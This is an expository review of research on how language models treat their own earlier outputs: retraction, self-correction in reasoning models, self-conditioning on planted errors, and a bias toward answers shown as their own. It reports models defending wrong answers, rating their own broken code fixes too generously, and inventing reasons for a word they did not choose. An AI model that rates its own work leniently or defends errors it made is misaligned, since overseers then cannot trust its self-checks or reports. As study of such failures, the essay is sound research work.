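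### Taking back an answer unprompted

A model can also withdraw an answer before anyone asks it to check. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, called this retraction and studied it in three small models. They used requests such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". A model might answer Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. They kept only wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separately, for example about where Clinton was born. Then they let the model continue writing after its answer.

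Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of these wrong answers, Olmo 2 7B 13% and Qwen2.5-7B 11%. When the task was to name the child of a celebrity's little-known parent, the rates were 15%, 1.5% and 3%, respectively. The models seldom retracted right answers, so they could retract selectively, but they did not retract most of their wrong answers.

To find out why, Yang and Jia looked at the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish right from wrong answers to unrelated trivia questions, then applied it to the activations just after the model's own answer. The probe's output was a poor guide to whether that answer was right, but a much better predictor of whether the model would retract it. Yang and Jia interpret this output as the model's momentary belief. On this reading, the model represents Clinton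 as a correct answer when it writes her name, rather than hiding a known error, even though it would give her real birthplace in response to another question.

The researchers also changed the activations directly. Pushing them toward "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, and pushing them toward "right" nearly stopped retraction. This shows that the activations influence the behavior, which the probe alone could not show. But the push toward "wrong" also made the models retract right answers, so it increased retraction without making the models better at telling right answers from wrong ones. "Belief" may also be too strong a word, because the probe might be responding to how well a name seems to fit the question. Clinton, who was a senator for New York, fits it very well.

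Part of the explanation is that Llama 3.1 stopped writing immediately after 74% of its answers to the politician-style questions, so it had no chance to retract them. When the researchers added the word "is" after the name, so that the model had to continue, it retracted 57% of its wrong answers instead of 26%. Adding "is" made no difference on the questions about celebrities' children.

### Reasoning models

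Yang and Jia left reasoning models out of their study because these models often retract their answers, with phrases like "Wait, no". The most detailed tests of whether such rechecking works are from 2025 and cover models weaker than today's.

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models write the first 100 tokens of a solution to a math problem. Another model planted an error in those tokens, for instance by moving a decimal point, and the first model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 96.4% of the GSM8K problems normally and 89.3% with the planted error. Another reasoning model, QwQ 32B, fell from 95.2% to 66.4%. The ordinary model Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the smallest models fell to around 10%.

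R1 evidently recovers from most errors of this kind, and ordinary models sometimes do too. When the altered working gave a worker's overtime rate as 1.5 times her normal pay, Llama 3.3 corrected it to the 1.2 stated in the problem. Silver and colleagues warn that planted errors may be unusually easy to spot, since the model would probably not have written them itself.

Reasoning models seem much less likely to change course once they have reached an answer. For *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions to math problems from each of eight reasoning models, including R1. They marked every point where the working reached a possible final answer, and treated everything after the first such point as reflection. More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the existing answer, and mostly fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection used between 17% and 48%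 of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures sound worse than they are. If most first answers are right, most reflections should confirm them. A model whose accuracy rose from 80% to 82% would have made a tenth of the possible improvement. The method also counts any error the model catches before its first complete answer as ordinary working, which is why R1 can do well in one study and seem to rarely change its answer in the other. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is stronger evidence of poor checking.

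Tasks without a single right answer may be harder to check. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions for a psychological test without copying existing ones. The models were told which questions had failed, so this was not intrinsic self-correction. They explained each failure and tried again, and the share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. The reasoning models improved no more than the others.

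Most of that rise could be luck. If the models had tried the failed questions again with the same 23% chance of success, they would have reached about 41%. They did slightly worse than this calculation predicts when they had to invent questions from scratch (28%, compared with 31%), but better when they could look for existing trick questions outside the test. Of the second attempts that failed, 85% failed in the same way as the first, even though the model had just written an explanation of what went wrong.

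## Does the model simply continue the transcript it is given?

The transcript explanation treats a conversation as a document that the model extends. It rests on three premises:

- Pretraining teaches a model to predict how a text is likely to continue.
- A text that already contains errors is more likely than other texts to contain further ones. A worksheet with three wrong sums probably came from someone who is bad at sums.
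- A model that has learned this pattern will give wrong continuations a higher probability after a text with errors in it, whoever wrote them.

A simple calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that 90% of the writers in the training data get 1% of their steps wrong, and the other 10% get 20% wrong. For a text by an unknown writer, the chance that the next step is wrong is 2.9%. After one error, it is

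$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2^2 + 0.9 \times 0.01^2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 14\%.$$

After two errors in a row, the chance of another is almost 20%. It rises because the errors make it likely that the text came from one of the careless writers, not because any writer has become more careless.

One weakness of this argument is that people often correct errors, so a false statement in a forum thread may also make a correction more likely. Another is that chat assistants have been through post-training, which rewards good answers over likely ones. The explanation therefore describes a tendency that starts in pretraining, and experiments are needed to show how much of it remains after post-training.

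It makes two testable predictions. If an experimenter edits the history, planted mistakes should raise the later error rate and corrected ones should lower it, even if the text stays the same length. It also shouldn't matter whether the model or the experimenter wrote the mistakes. (The label on a turn is part of the text, so a mistake in the assistant's turn could still be a stronger sign of how the assistant will continue than one in the user's. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, found that wrong answers in either turn lower accuracy.)

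### The baseline of independent errors

Long tasks often fail even if errors have no influence on one another. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of completing $t$ steps without a mistake is $p^t$. With $p = 0.99$, this falls below one half at 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula for the number of steps at which the chance of success drops to $s$:

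$$H_s = \left\lceil \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} \right\rceil.$$

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% moves the halfway point from 69 steps to 693, so a small gain in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls the formula only a baseline, because a model may recover from an error and the steps may depend on one another.

The formula $p^t$ gives the chance that the model has made no errors. Until the first error, the history contains no mistake for the model to imitate. So if models make their first mistake sooner than the formula predicts, the cause must be something else, such as longer text or harder steps.

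Results from realistic tasks don't settle the matter either. Ord (2025) suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that AI agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need for the task. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. This decline doesn't rule out errors leading to more errors, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks lowers the average failure rate over time even if the rate within each task stays constant. Suppose agents fail at 1% of the steps in half of the tasks and at 10% in the other half. The average failure rate starts at 5.5%. After 20 steps, most of the runs that haven't failed are on the easy tasks, so the average is down to about 2.2%.

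### A running sum with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem with a task in which every step is easy and requires no planning or factual knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the user sends one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with only the new total.

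The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made its first mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At 99% accuracy per turn, about half of the runs would have lasted 69 turns without one. Earlier errors can't explain the drop in accuracy, because there were none before the first mistake. The first turn may be easier than the rest because the total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number. On later turns it also has to add. The models were nearly perfect at lookups alone and at additions alone, but worse at keeping a running total.

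To test the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's replies with artificial ones in the same format, a chosen share of which were wrong. They then measured turn accuracy at turn 100, which is whether the model correctly adds the new number to its previous total. The previous total itself can be wrong, so one old mistake doesn't automatically make every later turn count as wrong.

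With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which suggests that a longer context does some harm on its own. Accuracy was lower still when the history contained more errors. Length can't explain this further decline, because the histories were equally long. The decline is called self-conditioning, and the transcript explanation predicts it. The errors lowered accuracy even though the experimenters had inserted them.

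Larger models handled long histories much better. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose. According to one of the paper's captions, self-conditioning even gets worse with size. That may partly be because a model with near-perfect accuracy has more accuracy to lose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, which helps when the examples are right but hurts when they are wrong.

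A problem the researchers ran into also supports the transcript explanation. They told Gemma 3 models to think step by step but removed the steps from earlier turns to save space. After a few turns, the models stopped writing out any steps, despite the instruction. They apparently followed the format of the earlier replies, with no error involved.

The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs by AI agents and judged that about 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. For instance, one agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent may repeat itself because it can't find a better approach, and nobody edited these histories to test whether the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

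### Do models that think first escape the effect?

Qwen3 models can also write private reasoning before each reply. With this reasoning turned on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may have made these models less likely to continue a text with the most probable next words. Alternatively, the model may work out each new turn independently because the software removes its reasoning from earlier turns. In the reasoning the researchers read, the models didn't refer to their earlier answers.

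That observation is hard to reconcile with the definition of turn accuracy. A model that ignores its earlier answers has to add up all the numbers again, which would give the true total. Under that definition, this total is wrong whenever the previous one was wrong. So either the models used the previous total without mentioning it, or this test compared their answers with the true total. If the tests without thinking also used the true total, the main result would be weaker, because a model could fail just by adding correctly to a wrong number.

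A second study suggests that reinforcement learning isn't enough to remove the effect. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The wrong solutions came from the three open models that did best on each test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

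| Model | Problem alone | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7 | 20.2 | 11.1 |

Qwen3 models lose much of their accuracy here, although they kept it in the running-sum test. One difference is that a wrong total is a single number the model can ignore, while these prompts contained a full line of flawed reasoning and an instruction to examine it. This favors the second reason, that thinking helped because the model could work without using its old answers. The leading commercial models lost only a few points, and almost none on some of the other competitions.

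A wrong solution from a fairly capable model could also mislead a rational reader, since such models are often right. To rule out this explanation, Cheng and colleagues told the models that the solution was wrong and warned them not to copy its answer. Accuracy still fell on most of the tests. In a number puzzle whose solutions can be compared step by step, the new attempts were also closer in structure to the wrong solution than attempts made without it. A model can apparently take into account that a solution is wrong and still continue along the same lines.

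### Carrying an error forward without making new ones

A wrong number can persist in a conversation without making further mistakes more likely. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B processed 400 records, one per message, with thinking turned off. For each record, the model wrote one line that began with a running count of the records. It also had to add two numbers, copy a code and flag any code it had seen before.

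Without interference, the model made no mistakes with the counter in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's own lines, around step 100, to make the counter 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model counted on correctly from the planted value, so the counter was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later.

This fits the idea that a model builds on whatever its context contains, but it isn't self-conditioning, because the model made no new counting errors. Those steps would count as correct under Sinha and colleagues' turn accuracy metric. Serval also points out that the task requires the model to carry the count forward, so the result doesn't show whether the model was continuing a pattern, treating its last line as correct or applying a rule such as "add one".

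When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, the model returned to the right number in all 20 runs, usually at the next step. So the wrong number persisted partly because the model's input didn't include the right one. A single reminder was less reliable. In another experiment, Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each message, which made the counter go wrong in 15 of 20 runs. One reminder after the first error had no visible effect in five of these 15 runs. In eight others, the model returned to the true count for at least five steps, but four of those runs later went wrong again. With a reminder before every message, the counter never went wrong, even though the irrelevant text was still there.

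Serval's results also suggest that a rising error rate is weak evidence of self-conditioning unless someone has also edited the history. The model's error rate in recognizing repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step to 1.1% after step 200. It also rose in the part of the data where the model had made no earlier mistakes of any kind, though that part contains only five late errors on each of the two machines. Some of the late repeats were harder because the original code was up to 300 steps back.

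Models also don't always build on a planted error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its written reasoning to a wrong one, and had it continue from there. The error led to a wrong answer in about 28% of cases. The model corrected the error in 27%, and in 45% it reached the right answer without mentioning it. A strict version of the transcript explanation, in which the model just extends the text it sees, can't easily account for the cases where it ignored the error.

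### What carries over in real chats

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) studied 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds each. GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models answered the users' messages with either the full history or a reduced one, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better.

Answer quality stayed comparable for three of the four models when the researchers replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, and also when they kept only the latest exchange. When they hid all the replies but kept the user's messages, quality held up for only one model. Deleting the entire history made the answers of all four clearly worse.

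In most of these tests, the earlier replies came from the original chats, where other models had written them. The researchers also ran a version in which they gave each model its own earlier replies. For GPT-OSS-20B and a small DeepSeek model, hiding the original replies gave worse results than keeping them, but hiding the model's own replies gave better results. Perhaps the original replies, from GPT-4 and other large commercial models, were better. The two models might also have relied more heavily on their own text. The comparison can't separate these explanations because both the author and the quality of the replies changed.

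To count harmful carry-over, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine 729 of GPT-5.2's replies in 150 conversations. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%), with at least one in 39% of the conversations. The most common problem, found in 39 replies, was following an earlier answer instead of the user's new instruction. Another 30 replies reused unsuitable code, and 27, or about 4% of all the replies examined, repeated a false statement.

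In an example from the smaller Qwen3-4B, the user asked for a paper on novels with child narrators. The model's list included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, both of which have adult narrators. When the user then asked for an abstract of another text on the subject, which mentioned neither book, the model listed them again. It didn't list them when its earlier replies were hidden.

The researchers also tested whether the problem came from the length of the history. They took the 96 flagged GPT-5.2 replies in the three largest groups, replaced all the earlier assistant turns with unrelated text of the same length, and had the model answer again. The judge found no carry-over in any of the 96 new replies.

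This result is weaker evidence than it seems. The judge was looking for harmful influence from earlier replies, and a Wikipedia passage on another subject gives the model hardly anything to carry over. If GPT-5.2 made the same false statement again because its own knowledge was wrong, the judge would have had no earlier statement to trace it to. The researchers also reran only the flagged replies. Some of these would probably not have been flagged on a second attempt with the original history, but the researchers report no such rerun. The test does show that length alone doesn't produce this kind of error, but it doesn't show how many errors the old replies caused.

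### Replaying conversations with the replies blanked out

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li and colleagues took finished sharded conversations, in which the user reveals a request piece by piece. They replaced every assistant reply before the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages unchanged, and had the same model write the final reply again.

Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from .550 to .577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shortening the history might have caused this gain by itself, so Li and colleagues also tried repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. In the 264 conversations in this test, the score rose by .069 with the short replacement and by .068 with the long one. The content of the old replies therefore affected the score, not just their length.

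The effect differed widely between tasks. Scores rose by .223 when the model had to choose API calls, which are commands to other software, but fell by .133 when it had to write a program. A model working on a program may need its earlier draft, even a flawed one. The effect also varied by model. DeepSeek V3.2 lost .149 on average, while the other four gained. Blank replies also form a transcript, and a history full of one-word answers may lead some models to give a less thorough final answer, much as Gemma 3 stopped writing out its steps.

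The table shows what happened on the four tasks that have right and wrong answers.

| Original result | Conversations | Right after blanking | Wrong after blanking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 595 | 303 (50.9%) | 292 |
| Right | 1,329 | 1,134 | 195 (14.7%) |

The model's own replies probably caused fewer than half of the failures, although they seem at first to have caused half. The 595 conversations are in that row because they had failed, and some would have succeeded on a second try with nothing changed, since these models don't always give the same answer twice, even at a temperature of zero.

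Li and colleagues report no rerun with the original history, but the table gives some idea of what one would show. If blanking the replies had no effect, the new final reply would just be a second draw from the same distribution. Changes from wrong to right should then be about as common as changes from right to wrong. There were 108 more of the former, which is too many for chance. If all 195 losses were bad luck, good luck would explain about 195 of the rescues, and blanking would account for the other 108, or 18% of the failures. If reruns seldom change a result, blanking caused most of the rescues and most of the losses too. In both cases, overall accuracy rose from 69% to 75%. (If these conversations stopped at the first correct answer, as in Laban and colleagues' original test, reruns alone would produce more losses than rescues, and the benefit of blanking would be somewhat larger.)

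Li and colleagues also tried to find out which replies made the results worse. They chose 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with the full request, blanked one reply at a time, and let the model rewrite everything after it. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one edit improved the result. On the tasks with right and wrong answers, at least one edit turned failure into success in 48.4% of conversations.

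Luck is a bigger problem here, because each conversation had about six chances to improve. If rerunning a failed conversation succeeded only 10% of the time, 47% of them would succeed at least once in six independent attempts, even if the edits had no effect. Conversations that had failed outright also couldn't get any worse, so random changes could only raise the average. When the researchers repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. Some single replies probably cause a conversation to fail, but the experiment doesn't show how often.

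### Why deleting old replies is no general remedy

Some tasks don't require most of the earlier transcript. In the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues got much better results by showing the model only the most recent turns. This works because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. Asking the model to check its previous total before each step worked less well. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks filled up their context, and the Qwen3 thinking models made new arithmetic errors while checking.

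Most conversations depend more on their history. Huang, Choshen and colleagues classified 36.4% of the users' later messages as new requests that make sense on their own. The rest were follow-ups, and some of these make no sense without the earlier reply. For example, one user asked for references and then wrote, "The second one is not working." A model can't identify that reference without access to its earlier list.

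Deleting only the harmful replies might work better, but that requires identifying them. In Li and colleagues' single edits, a reply's position in the conversation poorly predicted whether removing it would help. Huang, Choshen and colleagues trained a classifier to decide when GPT-5.2 needs its earlier replies, but it predicted the judge's preferences only weakly. Used with a penalty for long histories, it cut the text by 13% while preserving more than 99% of the performance, so its main benefit was making the model less expensive to run.

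Removing old replies may not be enough for a model to succeed, even when those replies do hold it back. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), models revised their drafts using precise feedback on what was wrong. Deleting the earlier drafts and feedback raised the chance of breaking out of a failed pattern at the next step by 42 percentage points for a Llama model and 49 for a GLM model, but most of the new attempts still didn't meet all the requirements. In a smaller test with the GLM model, the rate of breaking out rose from 10% to 67% as the researchers removed more of the history, while final success never exceeded 5%.

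## Does the model favour an answer because it is its own?

Deleting a model's old replies can change what it writes next, but that doesn't show whether the model was influenced by the replies being its own. According to the consistency-seeking explanation, a model gives a claim extra weight when the model itself made it. This is different from coherence, the tendency of any text to agree with what comes before it. Coherence is enough for Zhang and colleagues' account of snowballing, since an explanation has to fit the "Yes" or "No" before it, whoever wrote that word. To test for consistency-seeking, an experimenter has to keep the claim the same and change only who appears to have made it.

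Even then, the result has two possible explanations. Suppose an engineer tells a meeting that a bridge can carry 40 tons, and a colleague later questions the figure. She might stand by it out of commitment, because she has said it and doesn't want to go back on it. Or she might treat her earlier statement as evidence, reasoning that she wouldn't have said 40 without checking. If she then learns that she read the figure from the wrong page, her statement is no longer evidence, but she may still be reluctant to take it back.

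### When an earlier answer is good evidence

A model's earlier answer is useful evidence if it rests on something the model can no longer see. An assistant might read a long contract and report that the notice period is 60 days. If the software later drops the contract from the context, that reply is the best information left. The same is true of an answer reached through long private reasoning that the software has since removed.

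A short factual question is different because the model can work out again everything that went into its first answer. The question is still in the context, and the model's knowledge hasn't changed. If the model became more confident because it saw its answer, it would be counting the same evidence twice.

Suppose a model is 75% sure of an answer, which is odds of 3 to 1. If it treats its own visible answer as a second opinion from an independent source that is right 75% of the time, it multiplies the odds by 3 again and gets 9 to 1, or 90%. In general, a model that starts at confidence $p$ and counts its answer twice ends up at

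$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

The gain is largest when $p$ is around 0.74, and it is never more than about 15 percentage points.

### Observing a choice and making one

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a more basic way in which a model can mistake its own output for evidence. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box the expert opens. If the model sees the expert open box 1, it can correctly conclude that the prize is there:

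$$P(\theta \mid a)=\frac{P(a\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(a\mid\theta')\,P(\theta')}=1 \quad\text{when } \theta=a.$$

Now the model has to choose a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. In the records the expert opened each box half of the time, so the model picks one at random. If it then applies the same formula to its own choice, it becomes certain of finding the prize, whichever box it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The right calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which means that the choice didn't depend on where the prize was:

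$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Even if the expert had been right only 90% of the time, the model would be 90% sure of a box it had picked at random.

A language model writing a biography could treat its own guess as evidence about the person. People who write a date of birth have usually looked it up, so a date stated in the training data is informative about the person. A date the model guessed provides no such information, but if the model reads it like any other text, it will continue as if a well-informed writer had supplied it.

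Conditioning on one's own choices isn't always a mistake. If the context shows where the prize is, both calculations give the same result, and if it contains most of what the expert knew, the results are close. The model can also learn from the results of its choices, such as finding a frog in the box. Some choices also become true once they are made, so a model that names a variable "total" in a program can safely rely on that name from then on.

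In this kind of self-delusion, the model goes wrong because it treats its own guess as it would treat anyone else's words, not because it is consistency-seeking. To avoid the mistake, it would have to give its own words less weight. Ortega and colleagues' argument therefore supports the transcript explanation. A model that gives its own answers more weight than other people's must be doing something else as well.

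### Showing and hiding the first answer

The most thorough test of this is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025). The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city, then sent a second message inviting it to change its answer. The model could see its first answer in half of the cases, and in the other half the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

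The second message also described advice from another language model. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could choose its recommendation and its stated accuracy, from 50% (no better than a coin toss) to 100%. The adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or gave no answer. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 resulting conditions.

The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first one. The figure for no advice with the answer hidden is calculated from the averages.

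| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | almost never | never |
| None | about 12% | never |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

Gemma changed its answer much less often when that answer was shown to it. This may be rational, since a model with no new information has little reason to change its answer, and most of the 12% probably reflects the random sampling the researchers used. The model's confidence, which Kumaran and colleagues calculated from the probabilities it gave to the two options, is better evidence of bias. Without advice, this confidence was close to what it should have been when the answer was hidden, but 21 percentage points too high when the answer was shown, even though the model had received no new information. Counting the answer twice could explain at most 15 of those points.

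OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when they could see those answers. o1-preview, a reasoning model, changed its answer 18.1% of the time when the answer was shown and 42.6% of the time when it was hidden.

Kumaran and colleagues then tested two simpler explanations. One was that the model copies the visible answer without rereading the question. They gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed wrong answers 74.5% of the time and right ones 8.8% of the time, so it was clearly reading the question and not only copying. A weaker bias toward the visible answer could still matter on harder questions.

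The other explanation was that text in the context counts for more than knowledge the model has to recall. To test this, the researchers listed 400 invented cities and their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the facts and the answer were in the context. The effect was about as large as before. The model changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

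### An adviser who disagrees

Gemma was stubborn about answers it could see, but it also gave too much weight to advice against them. Kumaran and colleagues measured this by comparing its confidence with that of an ideal observer who follows Bayes' rule. Suppose the model is 75% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. If the model's answer is right, the adviser had a 30% chance of disagreeing with it, and if it is wrong, a 70% chance. The model's confidence should fall to

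$$\frac{0.75\times0.3}{0.75\times0.3+0.25\times0.7}=\frac{0.225}{0.400}\approx 0.56.$$

When there are two options, an ideal observer who receives opposing advice changes its answer only if the adviser's reliability exceeds the observer's confidence in that answer. Otherwise, the model should keep its answer but be less sure of it. Gemma changed its answer far more readily when its first answer was hidden.

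| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal observer switches if confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the most striking, because an adviser who is right half of the time provides no information at all.

When the answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, on average. Agreeing advice moved it only about 10% too far. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential, but they note that simple deference should also exaggerate the effect of agreeing advice.

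These two biases explain how a model can be both stubborn and quick to yield. In the example, the ideal drop in confidence is 19 points. If Gemma can't see its answer and overreacts by the average factor of 2.58, its confidence drops by 48 points, from 75% to 27%, and it switches. If it can see its answer, its confidence first rises by 21 points. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that opposing advice then has twice the proper effect, or 38 points here, which leaves the model at about 58%. It keeps its answer, and its confidence ends up close to the ideal 56%, but only because two errors happen to cancel out. (These are averages applied to a single case, so individual questions will vary.)

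Which bias is stronger depends on the model. When GPT-4o was shown its earlier answer and given no advice, it changed that answer in 0.7% of cases. When the adviser disagreed, it did so in 83.8% of cases, almost as often as when its earlier answer was hidden (87.9%). A user who asks such a model to reconsider may therefore find it stubborn or easily swayed, depending on whether they also suggest another answer.

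### Does it have to be the model's own answer?

To test whether ownership matters, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. The effect disappeared, and Gemma gave a different answer in 33.2% of cases when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

This is the best single piece of evidence for consistency-seeking. The answer seems to have stayed in the model's turn, since the researchers list changes only to the message that followed. If so, the same text in the same place had a large effect when the model took it to be its own and none when it didn't. If the effect came from coherence with the text or a pull toward copying it, it should have appeared in both cases.

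However, the new message also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the original message said nothing about the accuracy of Gemma's own answers. That difference could have led Gemma to ignore the answer regardless of who wrote it. Even so, it is odd that Gemma gave the other model's answer no weight, because a second model's answer is partly independent and should usually be stronger evidence than seeing one's own answer again.

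In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed each of the four options of multiple-choice questions either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message, then asked six open models how confident they were that the option was correct. Confidence was higher on average when the option was in the assistant's turn, by 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers measured it. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points. Deference to the user alone would have made the models more confident in options from the user's message.

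Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. For the open models, it totalled 135% to 243% when the options were in the user's message, and 198% to 315% when they were in the assistant's turn. Putting an answer in the assistant's turn therefore made the models more confident even in answers they had never chosen and would usually have rejected. They seem to assume that whatever is in the assistant's turn is probably right, rather than favour an answer because they chose it. Some of the gap may also come from wording, because the models were asked about "your answer" when it was in the assistant's turn and "the answer" when it was in the user's message.

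Real authorship seems to matter too. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for software bugs and then rate whether the fixes were correct. They measured the chance that a working fix was rated higher than a broken one. This figure was 0.99 when GPT-5 saw its own fixes in a new context, as part of a user's message. It fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 rated a fix in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it did both in the same reply. The figure dropped mainly because GPT-5 rated broken fixes more generously. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same GPT-5 fixes, and its figure stayed at 0.99 even when they appeared in its own turn.

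In this study, simply telling a model that it had written a piece of code made little difference to its ratings. That seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' result, in which a statement about authorship was enough to remove the effect. But Kumaran and colleagues told the model that an answer in its own turn was not its own, while Khullar and colleagues told it that it had written code in the user's message. A statement might be able to remove a model's impression that it wrote something, but not create that impression.

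### When a model's own words count against its answer

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) found a case where telling models that an argument was their own made their answers less stable, the opposite of what we would expect if models hold to commitments. They had seven models answer multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model was right, they showed it an argument for a wrong option, which the same model had written earlier under instructions to defend that option. They either presented the argument anonymously or told the model that it had produced the argument in an earlier session when asked the same question.

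Every model gave up correct answers more often when it saw the note. The average rate rose from 48.7% to 55.7%. For GPT-5.1 it rose from 23.4% to 30.4%, and for the small Qwen3.5-4B from 64.3% to 83.0%.

This is easier to explain if models treat their own words as evidence. The model had just given the correct answer, so that was its most recent commitment, yet the note added weight to an argument against it. The note was also misleading because it left out that the model had been following instructions, so a careful reader could reasonably have taken the argument more seriously. Alternatively, the model may have had two commitments and chosen the one that came with reasons. Any named source might also have made the argument more convincing, but the experiment had no version that credited it to someone else.

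### Words the model didn't choose

An answer counts as the model's own only if something marks it that way. The label on the turn could be that marker. An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) suggests that the model also has an internal marker.

The researcher gave Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind. The software then inserted a random word, such as "bread", in place of the model's answer. Next, the researcher asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. The models typically replied that it was an accident.

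The researcher then repeated the experiment, but added the pattern associated with "bread" to the model's activations while the model was processing the original sentence, before the planted reply. Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted the word as intentional. In one example, it made up a reason for having thought of bread, then backed away from that reason because it sounded so strange.

Adding the pattern for some other word didn't have the same effect, so the disturbance alone wasn't responsible. Adding the pattern for "bread" after the planted reply, while the model was being asked whether the reply was an accident, didn't have the effect either, so the model's answer depended on its activations before the reply. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in several other models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) likewise reports that models can detect concepts that researchers injected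 earlier in the context.

A model can judge whether a reply is its own without remembering a decision to write it. When it processes the later question, the activations for the original sentence are still available, either stored by the software or recomputed by the model from the same text. The model can therefore compare the reply with what it was likely to say at that point. If the reply fits, the model treats it as its own, even if someone else wrote it.

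The bread example also resembles snowballing on a small scale, since the model invented a reason to defend a word. But the model hadn't chosen that word, so a model can defend a claim it didn't make. The claim may only need to look like something the model would have said.

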